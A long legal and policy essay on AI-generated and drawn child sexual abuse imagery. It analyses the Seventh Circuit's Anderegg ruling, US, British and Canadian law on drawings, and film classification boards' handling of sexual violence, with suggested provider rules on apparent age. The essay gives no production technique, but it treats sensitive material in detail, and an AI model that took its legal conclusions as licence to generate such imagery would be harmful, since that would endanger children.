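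Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. He asked the trial judge, James Peterson, to dismiss the possession charge under *Stanley*. Peterson agreed, but kept the other three charges. The government appealed before trial, so the appeal judges had to assume that its allegations were true.

At oral argument, the government conceded that the charged images did not depict an actual child and that it could not link them to one. If investigators had traced any of them to a real child's photograph, prosecutors could have argued that *Ferber* and *Osborne* applied to that image. Because of the concession, they had to show that an obscene picture of an invented child deserves less protection at home than an obscene picture of adults.

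### Two attempts to get around Stanley

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the charge covered more than possession in the home. Section 1466A requires a link to interstate commerce, and prosecutors planned to prove that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded the software from the internet.

The Seventh Circuit was not convinced. Congress includes a commerce requirement in many criminal laws because the Constitution gives it no general power to punish crime, and the requirement usually has little to do with what makes the conduct wrong. Peterson had also pointed out that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly crossed state lines. The government admitted that, for this charge, it would rely only on Anderegg's possession of the images at home.

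The government also tried to limit *Stanley* to obscene material about adults. In a 2008 case, the U.S. Supreme Court had remarked that the government may not criminalise mere possession of obscene material "involving adults". The appeal judges read those words as referring to the established contrast between obscenity and real CSAM. They said *Stanley*'s reasoning had not depended on what the films showed, because the right came from the privacy of the home.

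This reading is reasonable, but others are possible. The justices in 1969 were not thinking about pictures of children, and they left open the possibility that compelling reasons could justify banning possession of other material. Much of the case therefore depended on whether the government had such reasons.

### Four arguments and a precedent

Prosecutors first argued that offenders may use synthetic images to groom children, persuading them to take part in sexual acts, just as they use real ones. The judges accepted that abusers show obscene pictures to their victims, and noted that Congress had found in 1996 that computer-made pictures carried the same risk. They also thought images indistinguishable from photographs might be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games discussed in 2002. But the U.S. Supreme Court had held that the government cannot keep material from adults because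 it may fall into children's hands, or ban speech because it makes some future crime more likely.

Anderegg's case shows how the law can deal with grooming without a ban on possession. Prosecutors charged him separately for allegedly sending images to a minor, though that charge came only after a child had received them.

The government also argued that regular use of AI-made material could make sex with children seem normal to the user and so endanger real children. In 2002 the Supreme Court had called the connection between such material and later abuse remote, and asked for one that was "significantly stronger" and "more direct". The Seventh Circuit thought the government could still win by showing such a connection, but the government offered no new support. The judges set passages from its 2001 and 2025 briefs side by side to show how little its argument had changed.

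The government's third argument was that banning synthetic CSAM would shrink the market for real CSAM. The U.S. Supreme Court had found this implausible. It reasoned that if buyers regarded the two as interchangeable, producers would switch to computer-made pictures, since few would risk prosecution for abusing real children when they did not need to.

That reasoning depends on an assumption about buyers that the Court did not test. Some may specifically want images of real children, and synthetic substitutes would do little to reduce their demand. Others might start with synthetic images and later seek out real ones. Either pattern would make the Court's prediction too optimistic, but neither would prove the government's claim that banning synthetic images shrinks the market.

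Finally, prosecutors argued that AI had made it much harder to prove that a picture shows a real child. They said a defendant with real abuse photographs could claim that a computer made them, and that investigators lost time looking for children who do not exist. The Supreme Court had responded to this kind of argument in 2002 by holding that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech that resembles it.

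Technology has strengthened this argument more than any other. In 2002 it was largely a prediction, but the appeal judges agreed that models can now make pictures "virtually indistinguishable" from real ones. They still considered it the same argument the Supreme Court had rejected. They quoted *Paxton*, the 2025 age-check decision, to support the point that a precedent remains binding even after technology has changed dramatically.

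The ruling also makes it harder to prosecute someone for keeping an apparently real photograph at home when the government cannot prove that the child exists. Section 1466A would have let prosecutors prove obscenity instead, but after *Anderegg*, a defendant in the Seventh Circuit can raise *Stanley* as a defense to that charge. Neither the opinion nor the concurrence cites a prosecution that failed because a jury could not tell whether a picture was real, so it is hard to say how often this will matter.

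### Does viewing lead to abuse?

The Seventh Circuit looked briefly at research on whether viewing such material leads people to abuse children. In a footnote, it called the results inconclusive and said its search was not exhaustive.

The most alarming figure came from a 2021 report by the U.S. Sentencing Commission, the agency that sets federal sentencing guidelines. Of the possession offenders it studied, 43.9% had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or during the offence that brought them to court. But that figure would include a man who abused a child and only later collected pictures, which cannot have caused the abuse. The report also covered only offenders whom federal authorities had caught and sentenced, and they may differ a good deal from those who were never caught.

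In an earlier report, from 2012, the same commission said that most current research suggested that viewing child pornography does not cause sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. It also cited some research in which the frequency of pornography use did not appear to predict reoffending among offenders already assessed as low-risk. This is reassuring only for low-risk offenders, and most people are probably more worried about what happens when other risk factors are present.

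The footnote also quotes a 2009 psychology paper by Kevin Williams and colleagues that lists three possible explanations for a link between deviant fantasies and behaviour. The fantasies might encourage the acts, the person might be reliving earlier acts, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, might cause both. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these.

All of this research was done before photorealistic image generators became widely available, so a court cannot learn from it what happens when someone can produce unlimited new images. A user might be satisfied with the images and leave children alone, or might grow bored and seek out a real child.

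The effect of this uncertainty depends on each country's legal standard. In *Butler*, the Canadian judges required only a reasoned apprehension of harm, and a government would have a good chance of meeting that standard here. The American government lost *Ashcroft* because it could not show a direct connection between the images and harm.

### What the ruling protects

The Seventh Circuit described the question before it as narrow. It held section 1466A's possession offence unconstitutional only as applied to the facts alleged against Anderegg, so the provision remains law.

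| Material | Making or distributing it | Keeping it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Obscene, showing adults | Government may punish it (*Miller*) | Protected (*Stanley*) |
| CSAM showing a real child, obscene or not | Government may punish it (*Ferber*) | Government may punish it (*Osborne*) |
| Fully synthetic image of a child, not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |
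| Fully synthetic image of a child, obscene | Banned by section 1466A; not at issue in the *Anderegg* appeal | Protected on the facts of *Anderegg* |
| Morphed image of a real child | Left open in 2002 | Left open in 2002 |

The appeal did not include the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. The distribution and transfer charges look straightforward, because *Stanley* has never covered giving obscene material to other people.

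Whether *Stanley* protects production is a harder question than whether it protects possession. The man in *Stanley* had films that somebody else had made, whereas a person with an image model can both make a picture and keep it. If the government may punish him for making it, the right to keep it does little to protect him. If it may not, *Stanley* also protects making obscene material in private, which the 1969 Court did not consider. The appeal judges mentioned the production charge only to show how limited their own question was.

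They also had no reason to consider what counts as the home under *Stanley*, because Anderegg's case involved a laptop and other devices that investigators found in a search. A user of a hosted service may keep pictures in an online account on the company's servers, and it is unclear whether *Stanley* would protect them there.

### The case for revisiting the 2002 decision

Judge John Lee wrote the court's opinion and a separate concurrence, which Judge Joshua Kolar joined. Lee wrote in the concurrence that the law compelled the result, but that the Supreme Court should give more guidance if a suitable case arises.

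Two justices foresaw this difficulty in 2002. Sandra Day O'Connor, who dissented in part, repeated the concern that advancing technology would soon make bans on real CSAM almost impossible to enforce. Clarence Thomas agreed with the outcome but wrote that the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of otherwise lawful images if defendants could escape conviction because nobody could prove a picture was real. Thomas is still on the Court and wrote its opinion in *Paxton*.

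Lee thought that day might have arrived. He cited the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs the CyberTipline, as saying that even pictures of invented children strain police resources and delay the identification of real victims. Another source warned that abusers may alter real pictures to look computer-made. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026), a memorandum for state legislators, also lists identifying victims among the main difficulties AI has created for police.

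Lee also cited data suggesting that the influx of AI-generated images reported to the CyberTipline is adding to investigators' workload. But the number of reports is not a count of images, victims or offenders, and it depends on how hard companies look. D'Andrea cites an estimate that users of Grok, xAI's system, produced about 23,000 sexual images depicting children in eleven days around the start of 2026. A model on someone's own laptop sends no reports, and the authorities learned of Anderegg only because he allegedly sent pictures through Instagram.

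Lee also pointed out that researchers had found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image models. If developers need real abuse images for training, demand for synthetic pictures could increase demand for real ones, which was the concern in *Osborne*. The government had not made this argument, and Lee acknowledged that the record contained too little evidence to assess it.

In Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*, a researcher explains that developers trained some public models on a large amount of explicit material and on images of children, and that the two sometimes overlapped. PACT, a child-protection group, objects in *Federal Appeals Court Holds That Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that AI-made images are "not created in a vacuum".

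The finding shows that images of a real child's abuse can contribute to a model, which is a serious wrong to the child. It is weaker evidence of a market, because it does not show that anyone paid for the images or abused a child to supply them. If the law depended on training data, two identical pictures could have different legal status because they came from different models, and prosecutors would have to prove what was in each dataset.

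Commentators have proposed changing different parts of the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that when the Supreme Court decided *Ashcroft* in 2002, it could not have imagined AI-made material at this scale, and that its reasons at least deserve another look. PACT also wants the Court to revisit *Ashcroft*. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, calls on the Court to clarify the law, but his title refers to a different part of it, an exception to obscenity law. In *Anderegg*, that exception was *Stanley*'s protection for the home.

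An exception to *Stanley* would be the smaller change. The Court could rely on its 1969 footnote to hold that the difficulty of identifying real children is a compelling reason to ban possessing obscene synthetic CSAM, even at home. Prosecutors would still have to prove obscenity, so a novel or film with serious value would remain protected. But police would gain a reason to search homes for pictures in which no child was harmed, and *Stanley*'s protection would begin to depend on what the material shows.

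Overturning the 2002 decision would go further. A law like the 1996 Act applies to anything that "appears to be" of a minor, whether or not it has artistic value, so it could apply to a drama in which a young-looking adult plays a teenager. A rule limited to computer-made images that viewers cannot distinguish from photographs would avoid much of this problem and would be close to the narrow category Thomas described.

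*7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted in September that the case would probably reach the Supreme Court. If it does, the government will need better evidence than it gave the Seventh Circuit. The strongest evidence would be cases in which people who possessed real abuse images escaped conviction by claiming that the images were computer-made.

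### A right to keep is no right to supply

Even if customers may lawfully keep these pictures at home, it does not follow that a provider may lawfully make them. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1973 in *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels of Super 8mm. Film*, a case about a customs seizure. It held that a person's right to possess obscene material at home does not give anyone else a right to sell or give it to him. The same decision let the government stop people from importing obscene material even for their own use, and *United States v. Orito*, also from 1973, let it punish them for carrying such material across state lines.

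*Stanley* protects a person's privacy at home from state intrusion. A company running a model on its own servers has no such privacy. When it makes a picture and sends it to a customer, it has at least arguably produced and distributed that picture, and section 1466A covers both acts. The customer might be protected from a possession charge, but the company could still be prosecuted for the same picture.

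The 2002 decision protects the supply of synthetic images that are not obscene, but this protection is a poor basis for a provider's business. Whether a picture is obscene depends on a jury's later view of local standards, and the provider would also have to be sure that the picture contained no real child's likeness. The government conceded that point in *Anderegg*, but a provider would have to be sure of it without such a concession.

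Reporting duties also make it harder for providers to allow computer-made images. Online platforms must report CSAM that they find on their services, and in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn expects them to report computer-made and real images alike, leaving prosecutors and courts to tell them apart. A provider that allowed computer-made images but reported real ones would have to make that distinction itself, with a safety classifier and a few seconds per picture, though trained investigators with a search warrant sometimes cannot.

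Anderegg allegedly made the images on his own machine with a downloadable model, so nobody else sent him the files. The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether a company that publishes such a model bears any responsibility for what users make with it.

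## Drawings and cartoons: when no one could be mistaken for real

Nobody looking at a cartoon wonders whether police should be searching for the child in it, so cartoons don't raise the problem that most troubled the judges in *Anderegg*. American prosecutors still use section 1466A against drawings, and in March 2026 an Arkansas man asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop them.

### Three American prosecutions

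In December 2019, investigators searched the home of Eddie Seaton, a patrol officer in Little Rock. On his computer they found three anime-style images of minors in sexually explicit conduct with an adult and, among the deleted files, about 300 CSAM images of real children. A jury convicted him of receiving the obscene drawings and of possessing the real material. He was sentenced to 84 months for the two offences together, so it is hard to tell what sentence he would have received for the drawings alone.

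In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (No. 25-7088), his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Court whether the First Amendment allows a conviction for "mere hand drawn pure cartoon images" that depict no real or real-looking child. They accepted that the government may have an interest in prosecuting AI images that nobody can tell from photographs, but argued that a cartoon is an easier case than those images.

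The Eighth Circuit had already rejected this in a three-page opinion, reprinted in Hall and Carpenter's *Appendix to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). The court's one argument was that the statute covers only obscene images, and obscenity has no protection whether the child is real or fictional. The lawyers replied that almost any juror will find a sexual drawing of a child offensive, so the obscenity requirement protects very little. That is probably true of most such drawings. But *Miller* also protects work of serious value, and judges can overrule a jury, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), which the petition cites.

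Sauer's *Waiver* (2026), a one-sentence letter from the Solicitor General dated 27 March, gave up the government's right to respond unless the Court requested a response. The Court does not normally take a case without requesting one.

Seaton's argument had already failed in the Fourth Circuit's *US v. Dwight Whorley* (2008). Whorley had used a computer at a Virginia job centre to download and print 20 obscene anime cartoons while on probation for a child pornography offence. He argued that "minor" in section 1466A must mean an actual child. The majority rejected this because the statute covers drawings and cartoons and states that the minor need not exist. Judge Roger Gregory dissented in part, in an opinion printed in *United States v. Whorley*, and would have reversed the section 1466A convictions for the cartoons and the convictions for text-only e-mails. According to Stanford CIS (2009),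 he wondered whether Nabokov could have been convicted for e-mailing excerpts of *Lolita*.

Whorley's 240-month sentence also covered photographs of real children and the e-mails, but the penalties for the separate counts show that, for sentencing, Congress already treats an obscene drawing of a minor as if it were a photograph. Prosecutors charged the same 20 cartoons twice. Under the ordinary federal law on receiving obscenity, each carried at most five years. Under section 1466A, each carried between 15 and 40 years because of his earlier conviction, the same range as for his photographs of real children.

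Christopher Handley's case came closer to testing a serious defence of comics. In 2006 customs officers intercepted a parcel from Japan containing seven books of manga (Japanese comics). GoCollect's *CBLDF to Serve as Special Consultant in PROTECT Act Manga Case* reports that the judge in *United States v. Handley* (2008), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Iowa, struck down two parts of section 1466A. One of them punished certain pictures for lacking serious value, without requiring the rest of the obscenity test. The charges that required obscenity survived. The article also includes a warning that the prosecution would limit artists' free expression, particularly in comics.

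No jury decided whether Handley's books were obscene. He pleaded guilty in May 2009, and the judge sentenced him to six months in prison and three years' supervised release, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2010). At trial, jurors would have had to judge each book as a whole, which might have shown how much legal protection a story gives the drawings in it. Seaton and Whorley had loose images, with much less context to consider.

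The three cases also show how little *Stanley* helps someone who collects drawings. Anderegg allegedly made his images at home, but Seaton and Whorley downloaded theirs, so prosecutors could charge them with receiving obscene material. The Fourth Circuit held that *Stanley* does not protect receipt, and Seaton's petition does not rely on *Stanley*.

### Britain asks what the picture is for

England, Wales and Northern Ireland have a separate offence for pictures that do not look like photographs. Section 62 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, in force since April 2010, makes it a crime to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. Prosecutors must prove all of the following:

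1. The image is pornographic, meaning that one must reasonably assume someone produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal.
2. It focuses solely or principally on a child's genitals or anal region, or portrays one of a list of sexual acts. Some of those acts need only take place in a child's presence.
3. It is "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character".

The offence applies even if the child is imaginary. The maximum sentence is three years, and a prosecution can start only with the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, or the equivalent in Northern Ireland. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that they had a legitimate reason for having the image, that they had not seen it and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that they were sent it without asking and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

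The first element has much of the effect that "taken as a whole" has in *Miller*. If an image belongs to a series that tells a story, and the series was not made mainly to arouse, a jury may find that the image is not pornographic even though it would be on its own. But only the series as found in the defendant's possession counts, so someone who saved a single panel from a graphic novel cannot point to the rest of the book, as a reader who owns the whole book can.

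Section 63, in the same chapter of the Act, *Images of children*, applies similar reasoning to films. It excludes images in a recording of a work that an official classification board has certified, so the owner doesn't have to argue about the content. The exclusion no longer applies if someone extracts a scene, or even one frame, and the extract appears intended for arousal. The screenwriter who asks an image model for a still before the film exists can't rely on section 63, because a generated still has no certificate.

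Which British law applies depends on how realistic the image is. According to the official explanatory notes to the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, section 62 excludes indecent photographs and "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. Those fall under an older law, the Protection of Children Act 1978. An image model can produce the same figures as a photograph or a cartoon, so changing the style changes which Act applies. A separate offence from 2026 covers image generators themselves.

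The 1978 Act's definition of a photograph includes a tracing or other image derived from all or part of a photograph. An indecent cartoon made from a real child's photograph may therefore count as a photograph in law, although no viewer would mistake it for one. This is important for any provider that lets users restyle their own pictures. The definition seems right, since the harm a morphed image does to a child does not depend on how realistic it looks.

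*Possession of prohibited images of children* (2013), an article in a criminal law journal, examined a proposal to widen the offence and argued that the law was already too broad and needed limits.

### Canada and the private sketchbook

In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada focused on harm to children, as it had focused on harm in *Butler*. The defendant challenged the ban on possessing child pornography. The majority held that a "person" under 18 includes an imaginary one, so the ban could cover a drawing. It upheld the law because Parliament needed only a reasoned apprehension of harm to justify it.

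The Court listed four links between possession and harm: the material encourages distorted beliefs about sex with children, feeds fantasies that incite offenders, helps abusers groom victims, and, when it shows real children, requires their abuse. The fourth link is the strongest, but it does not apply to a drawing from imagination. The other three are claims about what viewers do, and the Court did not require scientific proof of them.

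The court made up for this breadth by reading the law's protections generously. The defence of artistic merit covered any expression that people may reasonably view as art, and once a defendant had pointed to facts supporting it, prosecutors had to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The artist did not have to be good, so judges did not have to assess quality. Even so, Sharpe's trial judge recalled, in an account published by CIAJ (2002), a Canadian institute for the administration of justice, that the later trial depended mainly on experts who disagreed about what artistic merit was. Parliament replaced the defence in 2005. A defendant now needs a legitimate purpose related to art, and the act must not pose an undue risk of harm to people under 18.

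The majority also wrote two exceptions into the law, and one of them covers drawings. A person may possess written or visual work that he alone created, if he keeps it to himself and only for personal use. The judges thought punishing someone for private drawings came too close to punishing thought.

It is doubtful that this exception covers a picture from an image model. The user writes a request, but a company's system draws the picture and may keep a copy, so it is hard to argue that the user alone created it and alone holds it. If the model runs on the user's own laptop, the user may be the only one with a copy, but the model still does the drawing. The Court was thinking about diaries and drawings, and making those is a way of thinking to a greater degree than typing a request is.

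| | United States (federal) | England, Wales and Northern Ireland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually decides the case | Whether the drawing is obscene | Whether it was made mainly for arousal and is obscene in character | Whether it depicts someone under 18 in explicit sexual activity, and any defence |
| Effect of realism | None under section 1466A | Photograph-like images fall under a different Act | None on whether an imagined person counts |
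| Protection for art | Serious value defeats the charge | No separate defence, but the surrounding story counts | A defence, narrower since 2005 |
| Keeping it at home | Probably protected, though receiving it is not | An offence | Exempt if the owner alone made it, for personal use only |

### A caption that gives the character's age as 300

A sexual drawing might show a character who looks like a child, with a caption stating that she is a 300-year-old spirit. Hall and Carpenter make the best case for believing the caption. They argue that any age a juror assigns to a cartoon figure is an assumption, because the figure has no date of birth and need not age as humans do.

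British law deals with this most directly. It treats a figure as a child if the image gives the impression of a child, or if that is the predominant impression despite some adult physical features. A caption calling the figure an adult is unlikely to change the result, because the jury looks at the figure. The test in *Sharpe* is whether a reasonable observer would see the material as representing someone under 18. That wording leaves slightly more room to consider the surrounding story, but if the figure looks like a child and the label is implausible, the observer would probably still see a child.

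American law has no comparable definition for drawings. Prosecutors in a photograph case have to prove that a real person was a minor, and in *Whorley* the trial judge dismissed one of the photograph counts for lack of such evidence. A drawn figure has no actual age to prove. The Eighth Circuit described Seaton's figures as young boys and gave no test for doubtful cases. The instructions to his jury mentioned captions only as one factor in deciding whether a picture of someone's genitals was lascivious.

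Anyone can type "aged 300" into a prompt, so a provider that accepts stated ages has no effective age rule. A stated age is much more informative when it is low, because a user has little reason to invent the claim that a character is 14. The sensible rule is to let text lower the estimated age of a character but never raise it. This will block some pictures of characters whom the artist sincerely meant as adults, since some drawing styles give grown women large eyes and small faces. Those artists have a fair complaint, but accepting their stated ages would let any user bypass the rule.

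### What the BBFC counted

The BBFC, Britain's film classification board, has published research on drawn or animated pornography. Its staff used data from Comscore, which tracks internet use in consenting households, to find the 100 pornography sites most visited in the UK by people aged six and over. They also looked at the top 30 sites among children aged 6 to 12 and among those aged 6 to 17. They left out live webcam sites, which are unlikely to carry drawings.

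Half of the remaining top sites among children aged 6 to 12 specialised in non-photographic pornography. The share was 21% for ages 6 to 17 and zero when the sample included adults. Among the top 100 sites for all ages, 65% carried non-photographic material that might be harmful or amount to prohibited images, and 48% carried characters likely to be familiar or appealing to children.

These figures count sites, so the 50% does not mean that half of young children visit them, and it comes from a list of at most 30. The 65% is even less reliable. Because possessing prohibited images is a crime, the researchers avoided viewing the material and judged it by how the sites presented it. A site could be counted for a lurid title alone. The BBFC acknowledges that its investigation cannot establish what the material contained, how harmful it was or whether it was illegal.

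Even so, the contrast between age groups is large and suggests that cartoons attract young children to pornography in a way that photographs don't. That is a good argument for age checks on these sites, but weaker support for punishing an adult who keeps a drawing, because it measures what children visit and not what adult viewers go on to do.

For the second question, the BBFC relied on academics at the University of Lincoln, who reviewed existing research and consulted experts. They reported that abusers can use such drawings to groom children, that viewers can break a taboo without the guilt a similar photograph would cause, and that cartoon material could lead to more aggressive material. The grooming concern is the most concrete of these, but the charges in *Anderegg* showed that the law can deal with it without banning possession.

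### Should drawings count as photographs?

The case for treating drawings the same as photorealistic images is stronger than it first appears. A child who is being groomed may find a favourite cartoon character more persuasive than a photograph of a stranger. If the harm lies in teaching viewers to see children sexually, a skilled drawing could do that too. Equal treatment would also mean that providers don't have to distinguish painterly photographs from realistic paintings, which image models have made very hard to tell apart.

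Still, these arguments are unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the central wrong of CSAM is what happened to the child in it. A drawing made from imagination involves no such wrong, and no defendant could pass off real photographs as cartoons. The remaining argument is a prediction about viewers, and there is little evidence for it. Treating drawings like photographs would also threaten people with a serious reason to draw abuse, such as a survivor making a comic about her own childhood, because the work's merit would be no defence.

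On balance, the criminal law should treat drawings separately from images of real children, except when a drawing is derived from a real child's picture. Britain's law, which considers an image's purpose and sets a three-year maximum sentence, fits the harm better than the 15-year minimum Whorley faced for each cartoon.

A provider is in a different position, since its rules send nobody to prison and it would be making the picture itself. Some published rules, such as Stability AI's ban on content relating to sexual acts, apply to cartoons as much as to photographs, whatever the character's age. A company that permits explicit drawings of adults has to judge apparent age in every style its model can produce, and it has good reason to refuse any sexualised character who looks like a child. It can still help the survivor with the many pages of her comic that convey abuse without being sexually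 explicit.

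## How film classification boards judge sexual violence

Film classification boards have dealt for decades with assault scenes like the one the screenwriter wants a still from. They give films age ratings, and can require cuts or refuse a rating. In Britain, the BBFC rates cinema films on behalf of local councils, which license cinemas and have the final say. It has more power over videos, because the Video Recordings Act 1984 makes it illegal to supply one that the board has refused to classify.

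### Who watches and what they weigh

Two examiners normally watch a film at the BBFC, and difficult cases go to more senior staff. *A Serbian Film* (2010) is a drama about a retired pornographic actor whom a director lures into violent and abusive acts. Two examiners and two senior examiners saw it first, followed by the BBFC's head of policy, director, vice-presidents and president. The board also arranged an extra screening to get other examiners' opinions, which varied, according to *A Serbian Film*, the BBFC's published account of the case.

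Under the board's guidelines, examiners judge a scene in context, including the film's setting, its apparent intention, when it was made, what its likely audience expects, and any special merit. Most themes, including rape, are acceptable in principle at 18, and whether a lower rating is possible depends on how the film treats the theme.

In the BBFC's guide to sexual violence, the limits depend on the age rating. A film rated 12A may imply rape but not show it. A film rated 15 may show rape, but not in detail or at length. At 18, the board believes adults should be free to choose their own entertainment unless the material risks harm, so it may still intervene if a realistic portrayal encourages imitation or weakens viewers' empathy for others.

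The guide's examples show how much depends on presentation. *Tár*, a drama about a conductor who exploits younger women, keeps nearly all the abuse off screen. It still received a 15, partly because the audience starts out liking her. *The Last Duel* shows a rape in medieval France from both the victim's and the attacker's perspectives, and received an 18. A historical setting often helps lower a film's rating, but the board's research found that it does not make sexual violence less distressing to watch.

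The table gives the board's decisions on five films. Every version it passed received an 18.

| Film | Earlier decision | Later decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Straw Dogs* (1971) | Refused on video, 1999 | Passed uncut on video, 2002 |
| *I Spit on Your Grave* (1978) | Passed on video after cuts of 7 min 2 sec, 2001 | Passed after cuts of 2 min 54 sec, 2011 |
| *Irréversible* (2002) | Passed uncut for cinemas, 2002 | Passed on video with no cuts recorded, 2003 |
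| *A Serbian Film* (2010) | 49 cuts required, estimated at 3 min 48 sec, August 2010 | Passed after cuts of 4 min 12 sec, October 2010 |
| *The Human Centipede 2* (2011) | Refused, June 2011 | Passed after 32 cuts totalling 2 min 37 sec, October 2011 |

### A nine-minute scene without cuts

The French drama *Irréversible* has a rape scene that lasts about nine minutes. The board asked a clinical forensic psychiatrist whether it might harm viewers. The psychiatrist thought it would not, and agreed with the board that the scene was a harrowing portrayal of the brutality of rape. The Independent's *Film with nine-minute rape scene is passed by censors* reported that the scene had no explicit sexual images and was not designed to titillate. A spokeswoman said that shocking or unpleasant material did not by itself justify censoring a film for adults.

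The scene's length would have ruled out a 15 rating, but at 18 it mattered much less than how the director, Gaspar Noé, had filmed it. The British distributor, who had an obvious commercial interest, even argued that the length helped, because a shorter scene would be less shocking and defeat the purpose of an anti-violence film. The board came to a similar view of some of its own cuts to *I Spit on Your Grave*.

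In 2002 the BBFC warned that it would reconsider the risk of harm if the distributor submitted *Irréversible* for video, where people could watch the rape scene out of context and replay it. The BBFC's *Irreversible* record lists no cuts to the 2003 video. A generated still is closer to a paused video than to a cinema screening, because the viewer sees a single moment without the scenes around it.

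### Whose point of view?

In 2013, the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) passed the French film *Baise-moi* uncut, having required cuts years earlier. According to the BBFC's account of the film, *Baise-moi*, its policy on sexual violence by then focused on a few considerations, including whether a film makes the act look appealing, suggests that victims enjoy rape, or invites the viewer to become complicit.

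The *Human Centipede* films are a useful comparison because Tom Six wrote and directed all of them, and in each one a madman surgically joins his captives together. The board passed the first film uncut in 2010, refused to classify the second in 2011 and passed the final one uncut in 2015.

In the original, the surgery is a revolting medical experiment and the suspense comes from whether the victims will escape. The sequel shows events from the perspective of a man who is sexually obsessed with the original film. In refusing to classify the sequel, the BBFC (2011) objected that it presented the victims as little more than objects for his arousal and the audience's pleasure, and concluded that there was a "real, as opposed to a fanciful" risk of harm to viewers. The final film also contains sexual violence, but the BBFC's *The Human Centipede Series* describes its tone as much more comic and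 says these scenes lack eroticising elements.

The comparison isn't perfect. The sequel was also far more graphic than the original, so point of view can't account for the whole difference.

The board's treatment of the 2010 remake of *I Spit on Your Grave* is better evidence, because it could cut individual shots. The BBFC's *I Spit On Your Grave* explains that the board removed 43 seconds, including some of the shots in which the attackers film their victim with a camcorder. Much of the assault remained, but those shots seemed to make the viewer an accomplice to it.

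### When the victim seems willing

In *Straw Dogs*, two men rape a woman called Amy, and her response to the first rape is ambiguous. The version submitted to the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) for video in 1997 was an American edit that left out much of the second rape. According to the BBFC's *Straw Dogs* case study, the board thought this made the ambiguity worse. It offered the distributor a list of cuts totalling more than three minutes, but the distributor lost the rights to the film before it could make them, and the board formally refused that version in March 1999.

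In 2002 the board passed a longer version. Dandi's *Perceptions of sexual violence in films* attributes the decision to the restored footage, which made it clear that the second rape was brutal and that Amy had not welcomed the first. After taking advice from psychologists with experience of sex offenders, the board decided that the film posed no significant risk of harm.

The board found a similar problem when it reviewed its 2001 cuts to *I Spit on Your Grave*. The cuts had removed the most eroticised nudity but also some of the horror of the rapes. The board restored the material that emphasised horror and continued to cut shots that dwelt on nudity or on the attackers' enjoyment.

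A provider could easily repeat the mistake. If its model makes the screenwriter's scene milder by removing any sign of fear or injury, the result may look less violent, but it may also look as if the victim agreed. The BBFC would probably prefer the more distressing picture, as long as it didn't focus on her body.

### Children, and the limits of artistic purpose

The makers of *A Serbian Film* said it was an allegory about Serbia. The board accepted that the film was meant to shock and needed to, and it chose the cuts carefully to preserve the meaning of each scene. It also recognised that the film-makers had protected their young actors from anything disturbing or indecent. The film-makers had offered to show the board the dummies used in the most difficult scenes.

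Artistic purpose helped *Srpski Film* get a certificate, but the BBFC still required cuts to scenes that combined images of children with sexual material. Its record gives two reasons for the cuts: to remove portrayals of children in a sexualised or abusive context, and images that tended to eroticise or endorse sexual violence.

In minutes about a different work, the BBFC concluded that a scene contained a potentially indecent image of a child under the Protection of Children Act 1978, and that the film-makers' innocent intention made no difference. In 2002, the board also asked for cuts to the video of another French film, *À ma sœur!*, because it feared that abusers could use a scene of a 12-year-old's rape to groom children. The distributor of *Irréversible* pointed out that the film was available on video across Europe and North America.

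Australia's Classification Board refused *A Serbian Film* twice, once uncut and once in a modified version. It saw some artistic merit in the film but thought its impact too high and its depiction of sexual violence too explicit for an R18+ rating. The guidelines then in force allowed an R18+ film to imply sexual violence if the context justified it, according to *Restricted films*, a chapter of a 2011 Australian Senate committee report.

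### Documentaries as context for *Salò*

Pier Paolo Pasolini's *Salò* (1975) sets a novel by the Marquis de Sade in Fascist Italy, where four powerful men imprison, torture and sexually abuse a group of young people. Australian boards refused it until 1993, passed it that year, refused it again in 1998, and refused an edited version in 2008. In April 2010 the Classification Board passed a DVD of the film that included several documentaries about it. Two days later, the Minister for Home Affairs asked for a review.

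Five members of the review board watched the whole 292-minute DVD, heard from a civil liberties group and two family organisations, and upheld the R18+ rating by a majority. In its reasons, the Classification Review Board (2010) relied heavily on the DVD's documentaries. They explain the film's politics and show Pasolini carefully choosing camera angles on set, which reminds viewers that the events are staged. The majority thought this background would reduce the offence and the impact.

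They also found mitigating features in the film itself. Pasolini shot much of the violence from a great distance, the effects had dated, and the detached style was "totally devoid of any sense of titillation". Every viewer sees these features, but a viewer can skip the documentaries, and anyone who skips them sees almost the same film that earlier boards refused. The minority did not think the extra material reduced the impact enough.

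The members also disagreed about apparent age. The Australian code requires boards to refuse a film that depicts someone who "is, or appears to be" under 18 in a way likely to offend a reasonable adult. A family group claimed that one actor had been under 18 during filming. The distributor said all the actors were adults, and the review board had no further evidence. The majority called apparent age a subjective judgement and thought all the actors looked physically mature. They added that the film's context and style reduced any offence.

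The minority thought the same actors looked like children. They also relied on the script, in which characters repeatedly call the victims "boys and girls" and say that one was taken from a convent school. They considered the depictions exploitative whatever the actors' real ages.

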